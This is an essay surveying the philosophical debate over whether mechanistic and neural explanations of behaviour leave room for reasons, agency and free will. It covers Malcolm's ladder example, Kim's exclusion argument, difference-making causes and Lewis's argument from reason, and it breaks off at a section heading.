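# Mechanistic explanations of intelligence and whether they leave room for free will and agency

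## What mechanism, determinism, agency and free will mean

Free will is the control over one's own choices that people usually think necessary for moral responsibility. Greek and Roman writers asked how a choice could be free if earlier causes had already settled it, and medieval theologians asked how it could be free if God knew in advance what everyone would do. With the rise of modern science, the debate returned to causes, particularly those in the body and brain. If a physiologist could explain every movement a person makes, including speech and writing, by tracing nerve impulses and muscle contractions, it is not obvious what the person's reasons would contribute.

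Authors differ on what free will requires. *Free Will* (Watson, 1982), an anthology of philosophical essays, starts from the everyday sense in which some people have free will and others lack it because of phobias, addictions or brainwashing. The philosophical problem begins with the suspicion that the difference between the addict and everyone else matters much less than people suppose.

Agency is a less demanding capacity than free will. An agent acts for reasons rather than merely moving or being moved. For example, a person acts when they raise an arm to stop a taxi, but not when someone else forces the arm up. A toddler reaching for a biscuit is an agent in this sense, but few people would hold the toddler morally responsible for taking it. On most accounts, then, agency can exist without free will.

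### Mechanism and determinism

Mechanism is the thesis that physical processes can fully explain all human behaviour, including intelligent behaviour, without reference to purposes or reasons. The American philosopher Norman Malcolm (1968) made the thesis precise in *The Conceivability of Mechanism*. He imagined a finished theory of the nervous system that treats the human body as a causal system as complete as a gasoline engine. In this theory, chemical and electrical changes in nervous tissue make muscles contract, and the contractions move the limbs. Each law has the form "whenever an organism of structure S is in neural state q, it makes movement m", so anyone who knew the structure and the state could deduce the movement.

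The theory would explain all of a body's movements except those caused by outside forces, including the movements involved in playing chess and writing an essay. If one person says "Get up!" and another stands, it would explain the standing by tracing the effects of the sound waves through the ear and nerves to the legs, without mentioning what the words meant. Malcolm acknowledged in 1968 that nobody had such a theory, and nobody has one now.

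People ordinarily give purposive explanations of behaviour, which cite what the agent wants, believes or intends, such as "He is running to catch the bus". A neural explanation instead cites states of the nervous system and physical laws. Malcolm's imagined neural theory would explain a man's walk across a room in the same way whether or not he wanted to open a window, and even whether or not he walked there intentionally.

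Determinism is the thesis that the state of the world at one time, together with the laws of nature, fixes every later state. It concerns how events occur, whereas mechanism concerns how to explain them. *Tropism and Equivocation*, Strander's commentary on this debate, draws this contrast. The two are easy to confuse, partly because Malcolm introduced mechanism as a special application of physical determinism. But a mechanism can contain chance. In *Mechanism and Responsibility*, the philosopher Daniel Dennett (1973) described a movement that looks like a well-aimed kick until a doctor discovers that a freak epileptic discharge in the brain made the leg muscles contract. If the discharge was truly random, so that nothing earlier fixed whether it would happen, then determinism is false. The explanation of the kick is still entirely mechanical and does not include any grudge the kicker held.

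In a hypothetical world, people always do what they judge best after weighing their reasons, and their upbringing and evidence fix what they judge best. A woman in this world has two job offers. Someone who knew her values and the terms of both offers could work out which she will accept. Only one future is possible for her, but her own reasoning brings it about.

Philosophers disagree about whether determinism implies mechanism. Strander holds that it does. Watson argues that determinism itself does not rule out laws that operate through a person's deliberation, though he reports that many philosophers think concepts like intention and choice are unsuited to strict laws. The answer depends largely on which laws fix a person's movements, which the definition of determinism does not specify. If the laws of physics alone fix every bodily movement, then a physical explanation of every movement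 exists in principle, and mechanism follows. It does not follow if some of the basic laws concern beliefs and aims.

So refuting determinism would not be enough to preserve the role of reasons in explaining behaviour. Watson points out that a probabilistic science of behaviour would threaten to displace purposes just as much as a deterministic one. The philosopher Ted Honderich remarked that he could not hold a corkscrew's behaviour against it because it could have done nothing else. Watson thinks this explanation is wrong, since a corkscrew that failed at random would be no more to blame. In his view, a corkscrew is not to blame because it does not act for reasons.

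### From clockwork to computers

The idea that living bodies are machines took hold in the seventeenth century. The French philosopher René Descartes compared digestion, heartbeat, sleep, memory and appetite to the movements of a clock, which follow from its weights and wheels. He noticed that people blink when a friend jabs a hand towards their eyes, even though they know that no blow is coming. He explained this as a motion that travels from the eye to the brain and out to the eyelids without any decision. Descartes held that animals were only machines, but that human thought and will belonged to an immaterial soul. In *Man a Machine* (1747), the physician Julien Offray de La Mettrie argued that humans were machines too and denied that the soul was a separate substance, citing the way that sleep, food and drugs alter mind and body together. Those observations are good evidence that the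 mind depends on the body, but weaker evidence that the mind is entirely physical, since someone who believes in an immaterial soul can also accept that drugs affect it.

The English biologist T. H. Huxley gave the idea its best-known Victorian form in *On the Hypothesis that Animals Are Automata, and Its History* (1874). He rejected Descartes's view that animals feel nothing, reasoning that they have a less developed form of the part of the brain on which consciousness seems to depend in humans. But he thought that their consciousness had no effect on their behaviour. He compared it to the steam whistle of a locomotive, which accompanies the engine's working without influencing the machinery, and he saw no reason to treat humans differently: "We are conscious automata." Philosophers now call this view epiphenomenalism, which holds that brain states cause mental states and that mental states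 cause nothing. On this view, when someone burns a hand and pulls it away, activity in the nerves causes both the pain and the movement, and the pain plays no part in causing the movement.

Huxley's evidence came from cases where complicated behaviour seemed to happen without consciousness. Frogs that he took to be unconscious could still hop, swim and avoid obstacles. During recurrent abnormal states, a patient of a Dr Mesnet would keep writing a letter while an observer pulled sheet after sheet from under his pen. He signed the last sheet, then "read over" the blank page, adding corrections where the words would have been. Huxley admitted that nobody could prove the man unconscious. Even if he was, the case would show only that such behaviour can happen without consciousness, not that consciousness does nothing when it is present.

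Huxley thought people have free will in the only intelligible sense, which is that they can do what they want. A greyhound that chases a hare is free in the same sense, he argued, and becomes unfree only when a leash holds it back. It is free even though the sight of the hare, acting through its eyes and brain, causes both the desire and the chase. The Genevan naturalist Charles Bonnet, whom Huxley quoted at length, had been less sure. Bonnet imagined an automaton that copies every human action, then added a soul that watches the movements and believes it causes them. He asked whether such a being would be free, and whether the vivid feeling of freedom could be reconciled with this hypothesis.

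In the twentieth century the computer replaced the clock and the steam engine as the usual comparison. This changed the argument because a computer can play chess, and people are tempted to credit it with reasons for its moves, as they never were with a clock. Dennett observed that one could in principle predict a chess computer's next move by following the physical changes inside it, but that an opponent does far better to ask which move would be sensible. He used the term "intentional stance" for predicting a system's behavior by treating it as having beliefs and desires and acting sensibly on them.

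### Three threats to free will

The philosopher Christian List writes in *The Naturalistic Case for Free Will*, on the Brains Blog, that sceptical arguments about free will often share one pattern. They assume that free will requires some property, claim that science finds no such property in the world, and conclude that there is no free will. The property may be goal-directed agency, a choice between alternative possibilities, or the power of mental states to cause actions. Popular books tend to treat these arguments as one, though they need different evidence and different replies.

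One worry is that people's reasons cannot explain their actions if physical causes already do. Dennett imagined a man who seems normal except that he never says the word "father". A psychoanalyst suspects unconscious hatred, and a layman suspects a bet. Then a neurosurgeon finds a tiny lesion in the speech centre of the man's brain, and both explanations fail. Malcolm argued that if every action had a complete neural explanation, every explanation that appeals to reasons would fail in the same way. This position, which Watson calls explanatory incompatibilism, threatens agency as well as free will.

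A separate worry is that only one future is possible. If determinism is true, the distant past and the laws of nature already settle each choice, and since nobody controls either of them, it seems that nobody could have chosen otherwise. Watson calls this position modal incompatibilism, where "modal" means concerning possibility and necessity. The worry doesn't depend on neurons, since it would also arise for immaterial souls if strict laws governed their decisions.

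Another worry is that conscious awareness of a decision comes too late to affect the action, or is inaccurate. The most famous evidence for this is the neuroscientist Benjamin Libet's finding that brain activity precedes the moment when people report deciding to move. In the extreme case, called epiphenomenalism, conscious intentions never contribute to action. A delay alone would not establish epiphenomenalism, because a person's reasons might influence the action before the person is aware of having decided.

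Resolving one of these worries may not resolve the others. Random events in the brain would make more than one future possible, but the epileptic kick shows that a person's reasons might still have no effect. Similarly, proof that intentions move limbs would not settle whether the person could have intended something else.

### Compatibilists, libertarians and sceptics

Positions on free will are usually defined in terms of determinism rather than mechanism. Compatibilists believe that free will can exist even if determinism is true, and incompatibilists believe that it cannot. Libertarians (unrelated to the political movement) are incompatibilists who believe that people have free will, so they must hold that determinism is false. Free-will sceptics believe that people lack the free will needed to deserve praise and blame.

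| Position | Can free will exist if determinism is true? | Do people have free will? | Is determinism true? | Philosophers who accept or lean towards it, 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compatibilism | Yes | Usually yes | No commitment | 59.2% |
| Libertarianism | No | Yes | No | 18.8% |
| Free-will scepticism | Usually no | No | No commitment | 11.2% |

Compatibilists need not believe in determinism, and Watson notes that many of them doubt or reject it. They defend compatibility anyway because they suspect that the self-determination incompatibilists demand could not exist in any world, deterministic or not. A sceptic may share that suspicion but conclude that nobody has the control needed to deserve praise or blame, since neither fixed causes nor chance could provide it.

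The percentages in the table come from the 2020 PhilPapers survey, which Bourget and Chalmers (2023) describe in *Philosophers on Philosophy*. They invited 7,685 philosophers, most of them in English-speaking countries and the rest publishing in English from elsewhere, and 1,785 (23 percent) completed the survey. PhilPeople's *Free will* (2020), the results page for this question, lists 1,758 respondents. About 11 percent gave another response, such as that they were undecided or found the question too unclear. Bourget and Chalmers warn that the raw figures may misrepresent the profession because the respondents were not a random sample.

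Opinion has moved slightly towards compatibilism, the majority view. In a comparison restricted to similar departments, PhilPeople reports that compatibilism rose from 59.1 percent in 2009 to 62.8 percent in 2020, while libertarianism fell from 13.8 to 12.8 percent and the denial of free will from 12.2 to 10.0 percent. These figures are weak evidence about which view is right, and Bourget and Chalmers themselves say it is unclear whether philosophy tends to converge on the truth. The survey question also did not ask whether neural explanations leave room for reasons, so a majority for compatibilism does not show that most respondents think they do.

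### Explaining intelligence without denying it

Explaining something scientifically can show that it doesn't exist, but often it doesn't. Chemists who came to understand combustion stopped believing in phlogiston, the substance that burning things supposedly gave off. Physiologists explained digestion without casting doubt on whether it happens. According to Watson, if explanatory incompatibilists were right and the physical explanations succeeded, human agency would join phlogiston and other discarded concepts. Those who think mechanism is harmless expect that intelligence, like digestion, will still be considered real once it is explained.

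List uses unemployment as a comparison. Quantum mechanics has no concept of unemployment, but unemployment still exists, and economists both explain it and use it to explain other things. The comparison refutes the argument that something doesn't exist if physics has no term for it. It is a weaker reply to Malcolm, who objected that a complete set of neural causes would leave nothing for intentions to cause.

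Dennett thought that examples such as lesions and seizures mislead people about physical explanations of behaviour. These explanations are short and leave no role for what the person believed, so readers expect the same of every physical explanation. He asked them to consider instead a physiologist who hands over "twenty volumes of fine print" describing the control system behind a man's ordinary behaviour. Strander, who discusses the passage, takes Dennett to mean that rationality comes in degrees and grows with the number of relevant considerations to which a system can respond. The volumes would explain, for example, how the man takes another road when he hears that the bridge is closed. Explaining how he does this is hardly evidence that he cannot do it. The explanation still leaves open whether he changed his route because he wanted to get home or only because certain neurons fired.

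## Neural causes and reasons in Malcolm's ladder example

In Malcolm's example, the wind blows a man's hat onto a roof, and he climbs a ladder to get it back. If someone asks why he climbed, the obvious answer is that he wanted his hat. Malcolm argued that this answer could not be true if the states of the man's nervous system were sufficient for every movement he made on the ladder. His critics mostly accept that a complete neural explanation is possible, but deny that it would make the man's wish for his hat irrelevant.

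### Two explanations of one climb

Malcolm wrote both kinds of explanation in the same form, with a general principle applied to a particular case.

| | Neural explanation | Purposive explanation |
|---|---|---|
| General principle | Whenever an organism of structure S is in neural state q, it makes movement m | Whenever someone has a goal and believes that an action is necessary for it, they do it unless something interferes |
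| The case | The man had structure S and was in state q | The man wanted his hat and believed he had to climb the ladder to get it, and nothing interfered |
| Conclusion | He made movement m | He climbed the ladder |
| How people know the principle | By experiment | By understanding the words |

Malcolm held that the purposive principle is true a priori, meaning that people can know it without observation. Suppose the man has a ladder, does not fear heights, does not suspect that someone will take the ladder away while he is on the roof, and has no other reason to avoid climbing. If he still stays on the ground, Malcolm argued, he does not really want his hat back. Neural principles, by contrast, depend on observation. A scientist who believes that a certain brain state raises the right arm may rule out broken bones and ropes and still find that the arm stays down.

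Therefore, no experiment could refute the purposive principle. An experiment could at most show that the principle applies to nobody, just as "bachelors are unmarried" would remain true if every man married. Malcolm also inferred that neural laws could not be more basic than purposive principles. He contrasted these principles with the rule that fasting produces hunger, which holds only because fasting starves the body's cells and would fail if fasting stopped doing so. A principle that is true because of what its words mean cannot fail in this way, so it does not depend on any law of nature.

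The principle stays true largely because of the phrase "unless something interferes." Malcolm discussed a youth who says he wants to be a trapeze artist but is too lazy to exercise. Laziness might be interfering with his goal, or it might show that he never had the goal, and Malcolm admitted that there may be no right answer. But the case against mechanism depends more on Malcolm's next claim, about what the man on the ladder would have done without his intention.

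### The argument that mechanism excludes intentions

Malcolm's argument has five steps:

1. If mechanism is true, the man's neural states, together with the laws of nature, are sufficient for all his movements on the ladder.
2. So he would have moved in exactly the same way even if he had not intended to fetch his hat, or even to climb.
3. An intention causes a movement only if the movement would not have happened without it.
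4. So the man's intention did not cause his movements, and no intention ever causes any movement.
5. People who have intentions act on them unless something interferes, and something does not always interfere. So if intentions never affect movements, nobody has intentions.

Malcolm considered the reply that people do have intentions but neural causes always interfere with them. He thought this was incoherent, because the concept of an intention is so closely tied to behaviour that a creature whose supposed intentions never had any effect would not have intentions.

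Malcolm illustrated the threat to action with a man who turns a knob and sees the door open. A hidden electric mechanism opened the door at that moment, so the man did not open it. If another mechanism turned the knob, he did not turn it either. He can still insist that he moved his hand, until a physiologist explains that movement too. Malcolm noticed that the last case is different, because people normally open a door by turning a knob but do not normally move their hands by doing something else. Still, he concluded that if mechanism were true, it would be wrong to credit the man with moving his hand.

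Malcolm thought mechanism would rule out even intentional actions done for no further purpose. Someone may paint a wall for no reason, but they still dip the brush in order to paint. If nobody did anything for a purpose, nobody could intentionally paint a wall. He added that nobody could consistently assert mechanism, since asserting something is an intentional act.

Some philosophers, including A. I. Melden, thought the two explanations could not conflict because reasons explain actions and neural states explain movements. Malcolm replied that both explain the same event, the man's going up the ladder. He thought that if the neural states fully account for this event, the intention had nothing to do with it.

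### Malcolm's answers to three mechanists

The crucial step is the counterfactual claim that the man would have moved in the same way without the intention. Malcolm tried to defend this claim against three kinds of mechanist.

An identity theorist holds that the intention is the neural state that moves the man's limbs, as lightning is an electrical discharge, so without the intention the cause of the movements would have been missing. Malcolm answered that it makes no sense to look for an intention's location in the brain. He also thought it hopeless to explain how having an intention and being in a neural state could be the same property. But he asked too much of his opponent. As Douglas Long (1979) pointed out in *Agents, Mechanisms, and Other Minds*, a mechanist needs to claim only that on this occasion the man's wanting the hat corresponded to some complex state of his body, and that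 without the want, crucial physical events would not have happened.

An epiphenomenalist holds that one neural state causes both the man's intention and his climb, and infers that without the intention, the neural state would have been absent too, so he would not have climbed. Malcolm objected that this view makes the link between intending and doing an accident of nature. The brain state that makes people climb ladders might always have produced the intention not to climb, and everyone might always have done the opposite of what they intended. Malcolm was right that this is absurd, but a simpler objection is that the absence of an effect does not imply the absence of its cause. Falling air pressure moves a barometer's needle and brings a storm, but the storm would still have come if someone had jammed the needle.

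A logical behaviourist holds that intending to climb is only behaviour, such as saying "I'll get it" and then climbing, so imagining the intention missing means imagining some of the behaviour missing. Malcolm described a man who intends to climb but stays on the ground because, just as he is about to start, it strikes him that he will look ridiculous. To explain this, a behaviourist would also have to define in terms of behaviour the wish not to look ridiculous and every other belief or desire that might have stopped him. Malcolm saw no reason to think that anyone could do this, and this is the most convincing of his three answers.

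### The boy and the technician

Malcolm knew that his logical argument might not persuade people who trusted science to settle the matter, so he also described what confirming mechanism might look like. A boy drops a ball and runs after it. A neurological technician can predict every movement of the boy's limbs from the states of his nervous system, without checking where the ball is. The technician can also make the boy run by altering those states. Onlookers cannot tell whether the boy is running on his own or the technician is making him run, and the same processes occur in his body either way. Malcolm thought that if technicians gave such demonstrations on a massive scale, people would stop believing that desires and intentions influenced anyone else's behaviour.

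Predicting what the boy will do differs from controlling him, however, because only control stops his behaviour from depending on the ball. A technician who only predicts can ignore the ball because light from it has already affected the boy's eyes and brain. If the ball rolls left, the boy's brain changes and he turns left. A technician who controls the boy can make him run straight on wherever the ball goes. This difference remains even if the processes in the boy's body happen to be the same in both cases on a particular afternoon.

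In a postscript, Malcolm admitted he was "not entirely convinced" that he was right about the main issue. He did not think he had proved that a complete neural explanation of a movement rules out a complete purposive one. But sounds still stopped seeming like speech to him when he thought of them as having neural causes, especially if he imagined a technician producing them. He wondered whether a misleading picture made him react this way, and hoped his paper would provoke a convincing defence of the opposite view.

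### Goldman on sufficient causes and necessary desires

The philosopher Alvin Goldman replied in 1969. He agreed that a desire can cause behaviour only if the behaviour would not have happened without it, leaving aside cases where two causes would each have been enough. But he denied that a sufficient neural cause makes the desire unnecessary. A neural state is sufficient if the behaviour follows whenever the state is present, but Malcolm's counterfactual concerns what happens when the intention is absent, and the neural state might then be absent too.

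Goldman later described one way this could happen. *Mechanism and Rationality* (Williamson, 1988), a thesis that defends Malcolm's conclusion, examines it in detail. Suppose that by a law of nature a person intends to fetch a hat exactly when they are in neural state N, and that the man's movements required N. Without the intention, he would not have been in N and so would not have climbed, even though his movements had a sufficient neural cause.

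This refutes the argument as Malcolm stated it. Mechanism implies that the neural state was enough to produce the climb, but not that the man would still have been in that state if he had not wanted his hat. Like Malcolm, many people infer the second claim from the first when they read about a mechanistic world.

Goldman did not show that the intention causes anything, though. Williamson imagines that by a law of nature all oranges, and nothing else, have five pips, and that only oranges cure a certain disease. Nothing without five pips could then cure the disease, but the pips would not cure it; the fruit's chemistry might. Similarly, the climb could require the intention without being caused by it. Williamson also doubts that each kind of intention goes with exactly one kind of brain state, since different brain states might amount to the same intention.

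### Davidson on reasons as causes

Donald Davidson argued in 1963 that reasons are causes. A man may have two reasons to climb a ladder, to get his hat and to inspect his roof, but climb it only to inspect the roof. Davidson thought that the reason a person acts on is the one that causes the action.

Davidson's later theory combined three claims that seem inconsistent: some mental events cause physical events, a strict law covers every pair of cause and effect, and no strict laws connect mental events to physical ones. His solution was that mental events that cause physical events are themselves physical, and that laws cover events only under certain descriptions. Williamson quotes Davidson's example of a hurricane, reported on one page of Tuesday's *Times*, that causes a catastrophe reported on another page of Wednesday's *Tribune*. Nobody expects to find a law about newspaper pages, or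 even about hurricanes and catastrophes. Similarly, the man's wanting his hat might be a neural event, and a law might connect it to his movements only when a physiologist describes it in neural terms. The desire and the neural cause would then be the same event, so they could not be rival causes of his movements.

Ted Honderich objected with an example about pears. When a shopper puts some green French pears on a scale, the pointer moves to two pounds because of their weight, not because they are green or French. Similarly, the neural event might move the man's legs only because of its electrical and chemical properties, and its being a desire for a hat might make no more difference than the pears' colour. This objection is compatible with Davidson's claim that the desire caused the climb, but it challenges the stronger ordinary belief that the man climbed because of what he wanted.

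Behaviour caused by a reason is also not always an action. Someone who wants to wake a neighbour might become so nervous at the thought that they drop a tray, and the crash wakes her. Their desire caused the noise, but they did not drop the tray on purpose. Davidson therefore required reasons to cause behaviour "in the right way". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Anomalous Monism* explains that his denial of strict psychological laws rules out a complete analysis of what the right way is.

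### Dennett and the intentional stance

Dennett rejected the principle that a mechanistic explanation displaces a purposive one. He first distinguished two ways of citing a belief. If a man's belief that a gun was loaded caused his heart attack, the belief explains the heart attack but does not make it reasonable. If he threw himself to the floor because he believed the gun was loaded, the belief does make his behaviour reasonable. Dennett thought that purposive explanations show behaviour to be reasonable in this way, which physiologists do not attempt when they trace nerve impulses.

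He distinguished three ways of predicting what a system will do:

- From the physical stance, people use the laws of nature and the system's actual physical state. They might predict that a computer will not respond because someone has unplugged it.
- From the design stance, people assume that the system will work as its designer intended. They might predict from a chess program's code how it will answer a particular move.
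- From the intentional stance, people assume that the system is rational as well as in working order. They might predict that a chess computer will make whichever reply is best for it.

Someone who takes the physical stance does not assume that the system is rational, but does not assume that it is irrational either. Dennett asked whether a desk calculator would give 108 as the product of 18 and 6. A person who knows arithmetic can say yes. If the calculator has just fallen on the floor, they may need to examine its parts. They might find that it had to display 108, and 108 would still be the correct answer. Dennett suspected that physical explanations seem to displace reasons because people mostly turn to them when something has broken.

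Dennett also answered the philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre, who held that behaviour is rational only if a relevant consideration could change it. MacIntyre concluded that causes operating independently of a person's deliberation could not fix rational behaviour. In reply, Dennett discussed a digger wasp that drags a paralysed cricket to its burrow, leaves it at the entrance and goes in to inspect. If an experimenter moves the cricket a few inches, the wasp drags it back and inspects the burrow again, and one wasp did this forty times. Dennett argued that any finite mechanism will have such blind spots, so humans must be imperfectly rational, but that this is no surprise. Strander notes that this reply treats MacIntyre as requiring sensitivity to every relevant consideration, when his definition required sensitivity only to some.

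Dennett had a better reply, which also applies to the technician who controls the boy. Arguments can affect a causal chain because they vibrate eardrums and change brains, so an attempt to argue someone out of an action might have changed its causes. Dennett's distinction is between inputs that inform a person and inputs that short-circuit them. A man who flinches when someone creeps up behind him and yells "flinch, please!" is not granting a request. The technician also short-circuits the boy, whereas the sight of a rolling ball informs him.

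Dennett extended the point to implanted beliefs. Suppose a surgeon makes Tom believe that he has an older brother in Cleveland. When someone at a party asks the brother's name, Tom is baffled, remembers that he was an only child and drops the belief. If he instead insists that he is an only child with an older brother, the surgeon has damaged his rationality. Dennett concluded that a person keeps a belief because it fits with their other beliefs, and that nobody can simply insert one.

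A weakness of the intentional stance as a defence of agency is that Dennett counted anything as an intentional system if people could successfully predict it by treating it as one, whether or not it really had beliefs. Puttergill (1997), in *Dennett's Compatibilism Considered*, accepts that such intentional explanations are compatible with mechanism but argues that they are too thin to support moral responsibility. Williamson complains that the approach leaves out whether mental states cause behaviour. List (2025), in *Can AI systems have free will?*, builds on Dennett's method but worries that it makes agency seem to depend largely on the observer. So Dennett gave good grounds for denying that neural explanations make purposive ones false, but he did not settle whether the man's desire helped to move his legs.

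### Kim's exclusion argument

Jaegwon Kim (1993) reopened the dispute between Malcolm and Goldman in *Mechanism, Purpose, and Explanatory Exclusion*, an essay first published in 1989. He argued that no event can have two explanations that are each complete and independent of the other. A physiologist and a friend of the man on the ladder can both explain his climb, but only if one explanation is incomplete or depends on the other. Kim later focused on causes rather than explanations. Applied to the ladder, his argument runs as follows:

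1. The man's desire for his hat depends on a state of his brain but is distinct from it.
2. That brain state was a sufficient cause of his movements.
3. If an event has a sufficient cause, nothing distinct from that cause also causes it, unless the event is overdetermined, like a death when two bullets strike the heart at once.
4. Ordinary actions are not overdetermined in this way.
5. Therefore the man's desire did not cause his movements.

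Unlike Malcolm, Kim did not conclude that mechanism abolishes desires. He was arguing against philosophers who think that everything depends on the physical but that mental states are distinct from physical ones. They could keep the desire as a cause by identifying it with the brain state, but they would then have to give up the claim that the two are distinct. Davidson had already held that the mental event and the physical event are the same event, but Kim's argument applies again to their properties, as Honderich's example of the pears suggests.

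The third premise is the most disputed. Moore (2016), in *Explanatory exclusion and mental explanation*, quotes Kim's argument that if a physiological event is sufficient for the climb, the climb should occur "whether or not any other event occurred". This repeats Malcolm's mistake, since the brain state might not have occurred without the desire. Kim also appealed to simplicity, the principle of not adding unnecessary causes. He once allowed that a desire could count as a cause because it depends on a brain state that causes the climb. Moore reports that Kim later dismissed this idea as "only a gimmick with no meaning", because it renames the facts without changing them.

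Another common reply is that neural and purposive explanations explain different things. A neural explanation might explain the exact motion of a hand, while a purposive one explains the casting of a vote. Campbell and Moore (2009) argue in *On Kim's exclusion principle* that none of the standard versions of this reply entirely succeeds. They also argue that Kim could keep his principle about explanations only by giving up his criticism of the view that mental states are distinct from the physical states they depend on.

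### Difference-making causes

List and the philosopher Peter Menzies answered Kim in 2009 with an account of causes as difference-makers. On their account, a factor is a difference-making cause of an effect if the effect occurs when the factor is present and would not have occurred without it. One tests this by considering the possible situations most similar to the actual one.

Suppose a woman at a meeting raises her arm to vote for a motion. On this occasion, her intention to vote yes consists of a specific pattern of firing in millions of neurons. A slightly different pattern, with a few neurons firing a millisecond later, would have been the same intention.

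| Possible cause | If it is present | If it had been absent | Difference-making cause? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The exact firing pattern | Her arm goes up | A slightly different pattern would probably have occurred, and her arm would still have gone up | No |
| Her intention to vote yes | Her arm goes up | She would have opposed the motion or abstained, and her arm would have stayed down | Yes |

The exact firing pattern is sufficient for the movement, but the movement depended on the woman's intention, not on that exact pattern. Kim's argument is therefore ambiguous about what "cause" means. If it means a sufficient cause, the woman's brain state may exclude other sufficient causes, but her intention can still make the difference to whether she votes. If it means a difference-making cause, finding a sufficient brain state does not show that it is the cause that excludes others. Either way,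 Kim has not shown that the woman's intention made no difference. List's definition of free will requires an agent's beliefs, desires and other intentional states to be the difference-making causes of their actions.

Whether the exact firing pattern made a difference depends on the effect in question and on how the brain works. The pattern may have made the difference to the precise path her hand followed through the air, because a slightly different pattern would have produced a slightly different path. It would also make a difference to her vote if small changes in firing often turned a yes vote into an abstention.

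Kim's defenders can object that making a difference is not the same as producing an effect. A gardener's failure to water a plant makes a difference to whether it dies, but the failure does not act on the plant's cells. Neurons do act on muscles, and on this view the intention contributes nothing further to the movement. The objection has some force if causing an action means physically producing the movement, but it is less clear that agency requires this. Whether the woman's vote expressed her opinion depends on whether she would have kept her arm down if she had opposed the motion.

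They can also replace the exact firing pattern with a broader neural property shared by all the patterns that amount to an intention to vote yes. If that property had been absent, her arm would have stayed down, so it passes the test too. A supporter of List and Menzies could reply that a neural property present in exactly the cases where she intends to vote yes hardly competes with the intention as a cause. But this reply comes close to identifying the property with the intention, as Kim recommended, and it would weaken the claim that the intention is a distinct cause.

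A more basic objection is that the test assumes the woman's intention could not have been absent while her brain stayed exactly the same. If Huxley was right that consciousness is a by-product of the brain, the same brain state could in principle occur without the intention, just as a storm can continue after someone jams the barometer's needle. The most similar situation without her intention might then be one in which her brain was unchanged and her arm still went up. List and Menzies can fairly make their assumption against Kim, who also held that a person's physical state fixes their mental state, but an epiphenomenalist like Huxley need not accept it.

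## Whether a machine can reason

Some philosophers have thought that mechanists defeat their own position by offering reasons for believing it. If physical causes produce every belief, they also produce the belief in mechanism, and it seems that nobody holds that belief because the evidence supports it. A separate argument uses a theorem of mathematical logic to conclude that no machine can do everything a human mathematician can. Either argument, if it worked, would refute mechanism without any research on the brain.

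### Lewis on the causes of belief

In *Miracles*, the literary scholar and Christian writer C. S. Lewis (1947) attacked naturalism, the view that only nature exists and that it is a single system in which every event happens because of other events. Naturalism is broader than mechanism, but the attack applies to both because both imply that a belief has causes that are not themselves reasons.

Lewis compared two explanations of why a man thinks a dog is dangerous. In one, the man has often seen the dog muzzled and has noticed that messengers avoid the house. In the other, a black dog bit him in childhood, and he has feared black dogs ever since. The muzzle supports his belief, while the childhood bite discredits it. People discount beliefs in this way all the time, Lewis observed. If a man with delirium tremens reports that the house is full of snakes, nobody bothers to look for them. Lewis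 turned the habit into a rule and drew a conclusion from it:

1. A belief is worthless if irrational causes fully explain it.
2. If naturalism is true, irrational causes, such as the movements of atoms, fully explain every belief.
3. So if naturalism is true, every belief is worthless, including the belief in naturalism.

Lewis found a short version of the argument in the writing of the biologist J. B. S. Haldane. If the motions of atoms in his brain wholly determined his thoughts, Haldane wrote, he had no reason to suppose that his beliefs were true, and so no reason to suppose that his brain was made of atoms. Lewis added that the problem with atoms as the cause of thought is that they would compel people to think in a certain way without honest argument, not that they are material.

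A naturalist might reply that natural selection weeded out people whose thinking often led them astray. Lewis answered that people know about natural selection only by inference, so the naturalist is already trusting reasoning. This is a fair answer to someone trying to prove from scratch that reasoning works. But a naturalist can have the more modest aim of explaining how a faculty that both sides already trust could have arisen.

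### Anscombe's reply

The philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe criticised the argument in a paper to the Oxford Socratic Club on 2 February 1948, when Lewis was the club's president. Smilde (2011) reconstructs the exchange in *What Lewis really did to Miracles*. Anscombe did not want to defend naturalism, but she thought the argument was a faulty way to attack it.

Anscombe objected that Lewis had confused irrational causes with non-rational ones. People distrust irrational causes, such as prejudice and wishful thinking, because they so often produce false beliefs. The firing of a neuron is non-rational, meaning neither reasonable nor unreasonable, and learning that neurons fired when someone reached a conclusion is no reason to doubt the conclusion. She also asked what Lewis could mean by wondering whether reasoning in general is "valid". People explain the word by contrasting good arguments with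 bad ones, so its meaning is unclear when it is applied to all reasoning at once.

Anscombe's most important point was that "why" and "because" are ambiguous. Someone who asks why a pupil believes there is no largest prime number may want to know how the pupil came to believe it or what shows that it is true. A neuroscientist might one day trace completely how each line of the proof came into the pupil's mind, but that would not reveal a mistake in the proof, which would have to be a line that does not follow from the lines before it. *The Argument from Reason Revisited* (Taliaferro, 2025) quotes her conclusion that if a man has good reasons and they are "genuinely his reasons", his thought is rational "whatever causal statement can be made about him".

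The philosopher Victor Reppert (2007), in *Anscombe's concession to Lewis*, objected that when we call a person's reasons "genuinely his", we are already making a claim about what produces and sustains his belief. Suppose a juror knows that the defendant's fingerprints were on the knife but would have thought him guilty anyway because of his accent. The juror has a good reason and can state it, but it is not why he believes the defendant is guilty. Davidson made the same point about actions, using the example of a man who has two reasons to climb a ladder but acts on only one. Reppert's objection is a good one. Anscombe was right that asking what caused a belief is different from asking what grounds there are for it, but whether someone believes something on good grounds seems to depend partly on what caused the belief.

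### What a calculator shows

Dennett's desk calculator is a good test of Lewis's rule because its circuits fully explain why it displays 108 for 18 × 6, and the answer is still correct. The seventh part (2013) of the blog series *C.S. Lewis's Argument against Naturalism* raises the same objection about computers, that they work entirely by cause and effect yet give the right answers.

Now suppose another calculator has a fault that makes it display 108 whatever anyone types. If someone types 18 × 6, both calculators display the correct answer, and both do so for purely physical reasons. Only the faulty one deserves distrust, because its answer does not depend on the question. It would also have displayed 108 for 18 × 7.

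The two explanations about the dog differ in the same way. The man who was bitten as a child would fear the dog however gentle it was, but the man who noticed the muzzle would have thought differently if he had seen the dog playing with the messengers. So causes discredit a belief when they would have produced it regardless of the evidence. Mechanism does not imply that all beliefs have such causes. Lewis's rule is plausible for delirium and childhood fears, but it does not extend to every physical cause.

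However, the calculator does not show that a machine can reason. It does not understand multiplication. Engineers who did understand it arranged the circuits, and Lewis could say that the calculator's correctness comes from them. The example shows that a process with a complete physical explanation can be reliable, but not that such a process can amount to seeing why an answer is right. Whether it can became the main issue when Lewis rewrote his chapter.

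### Lewis's revised argument

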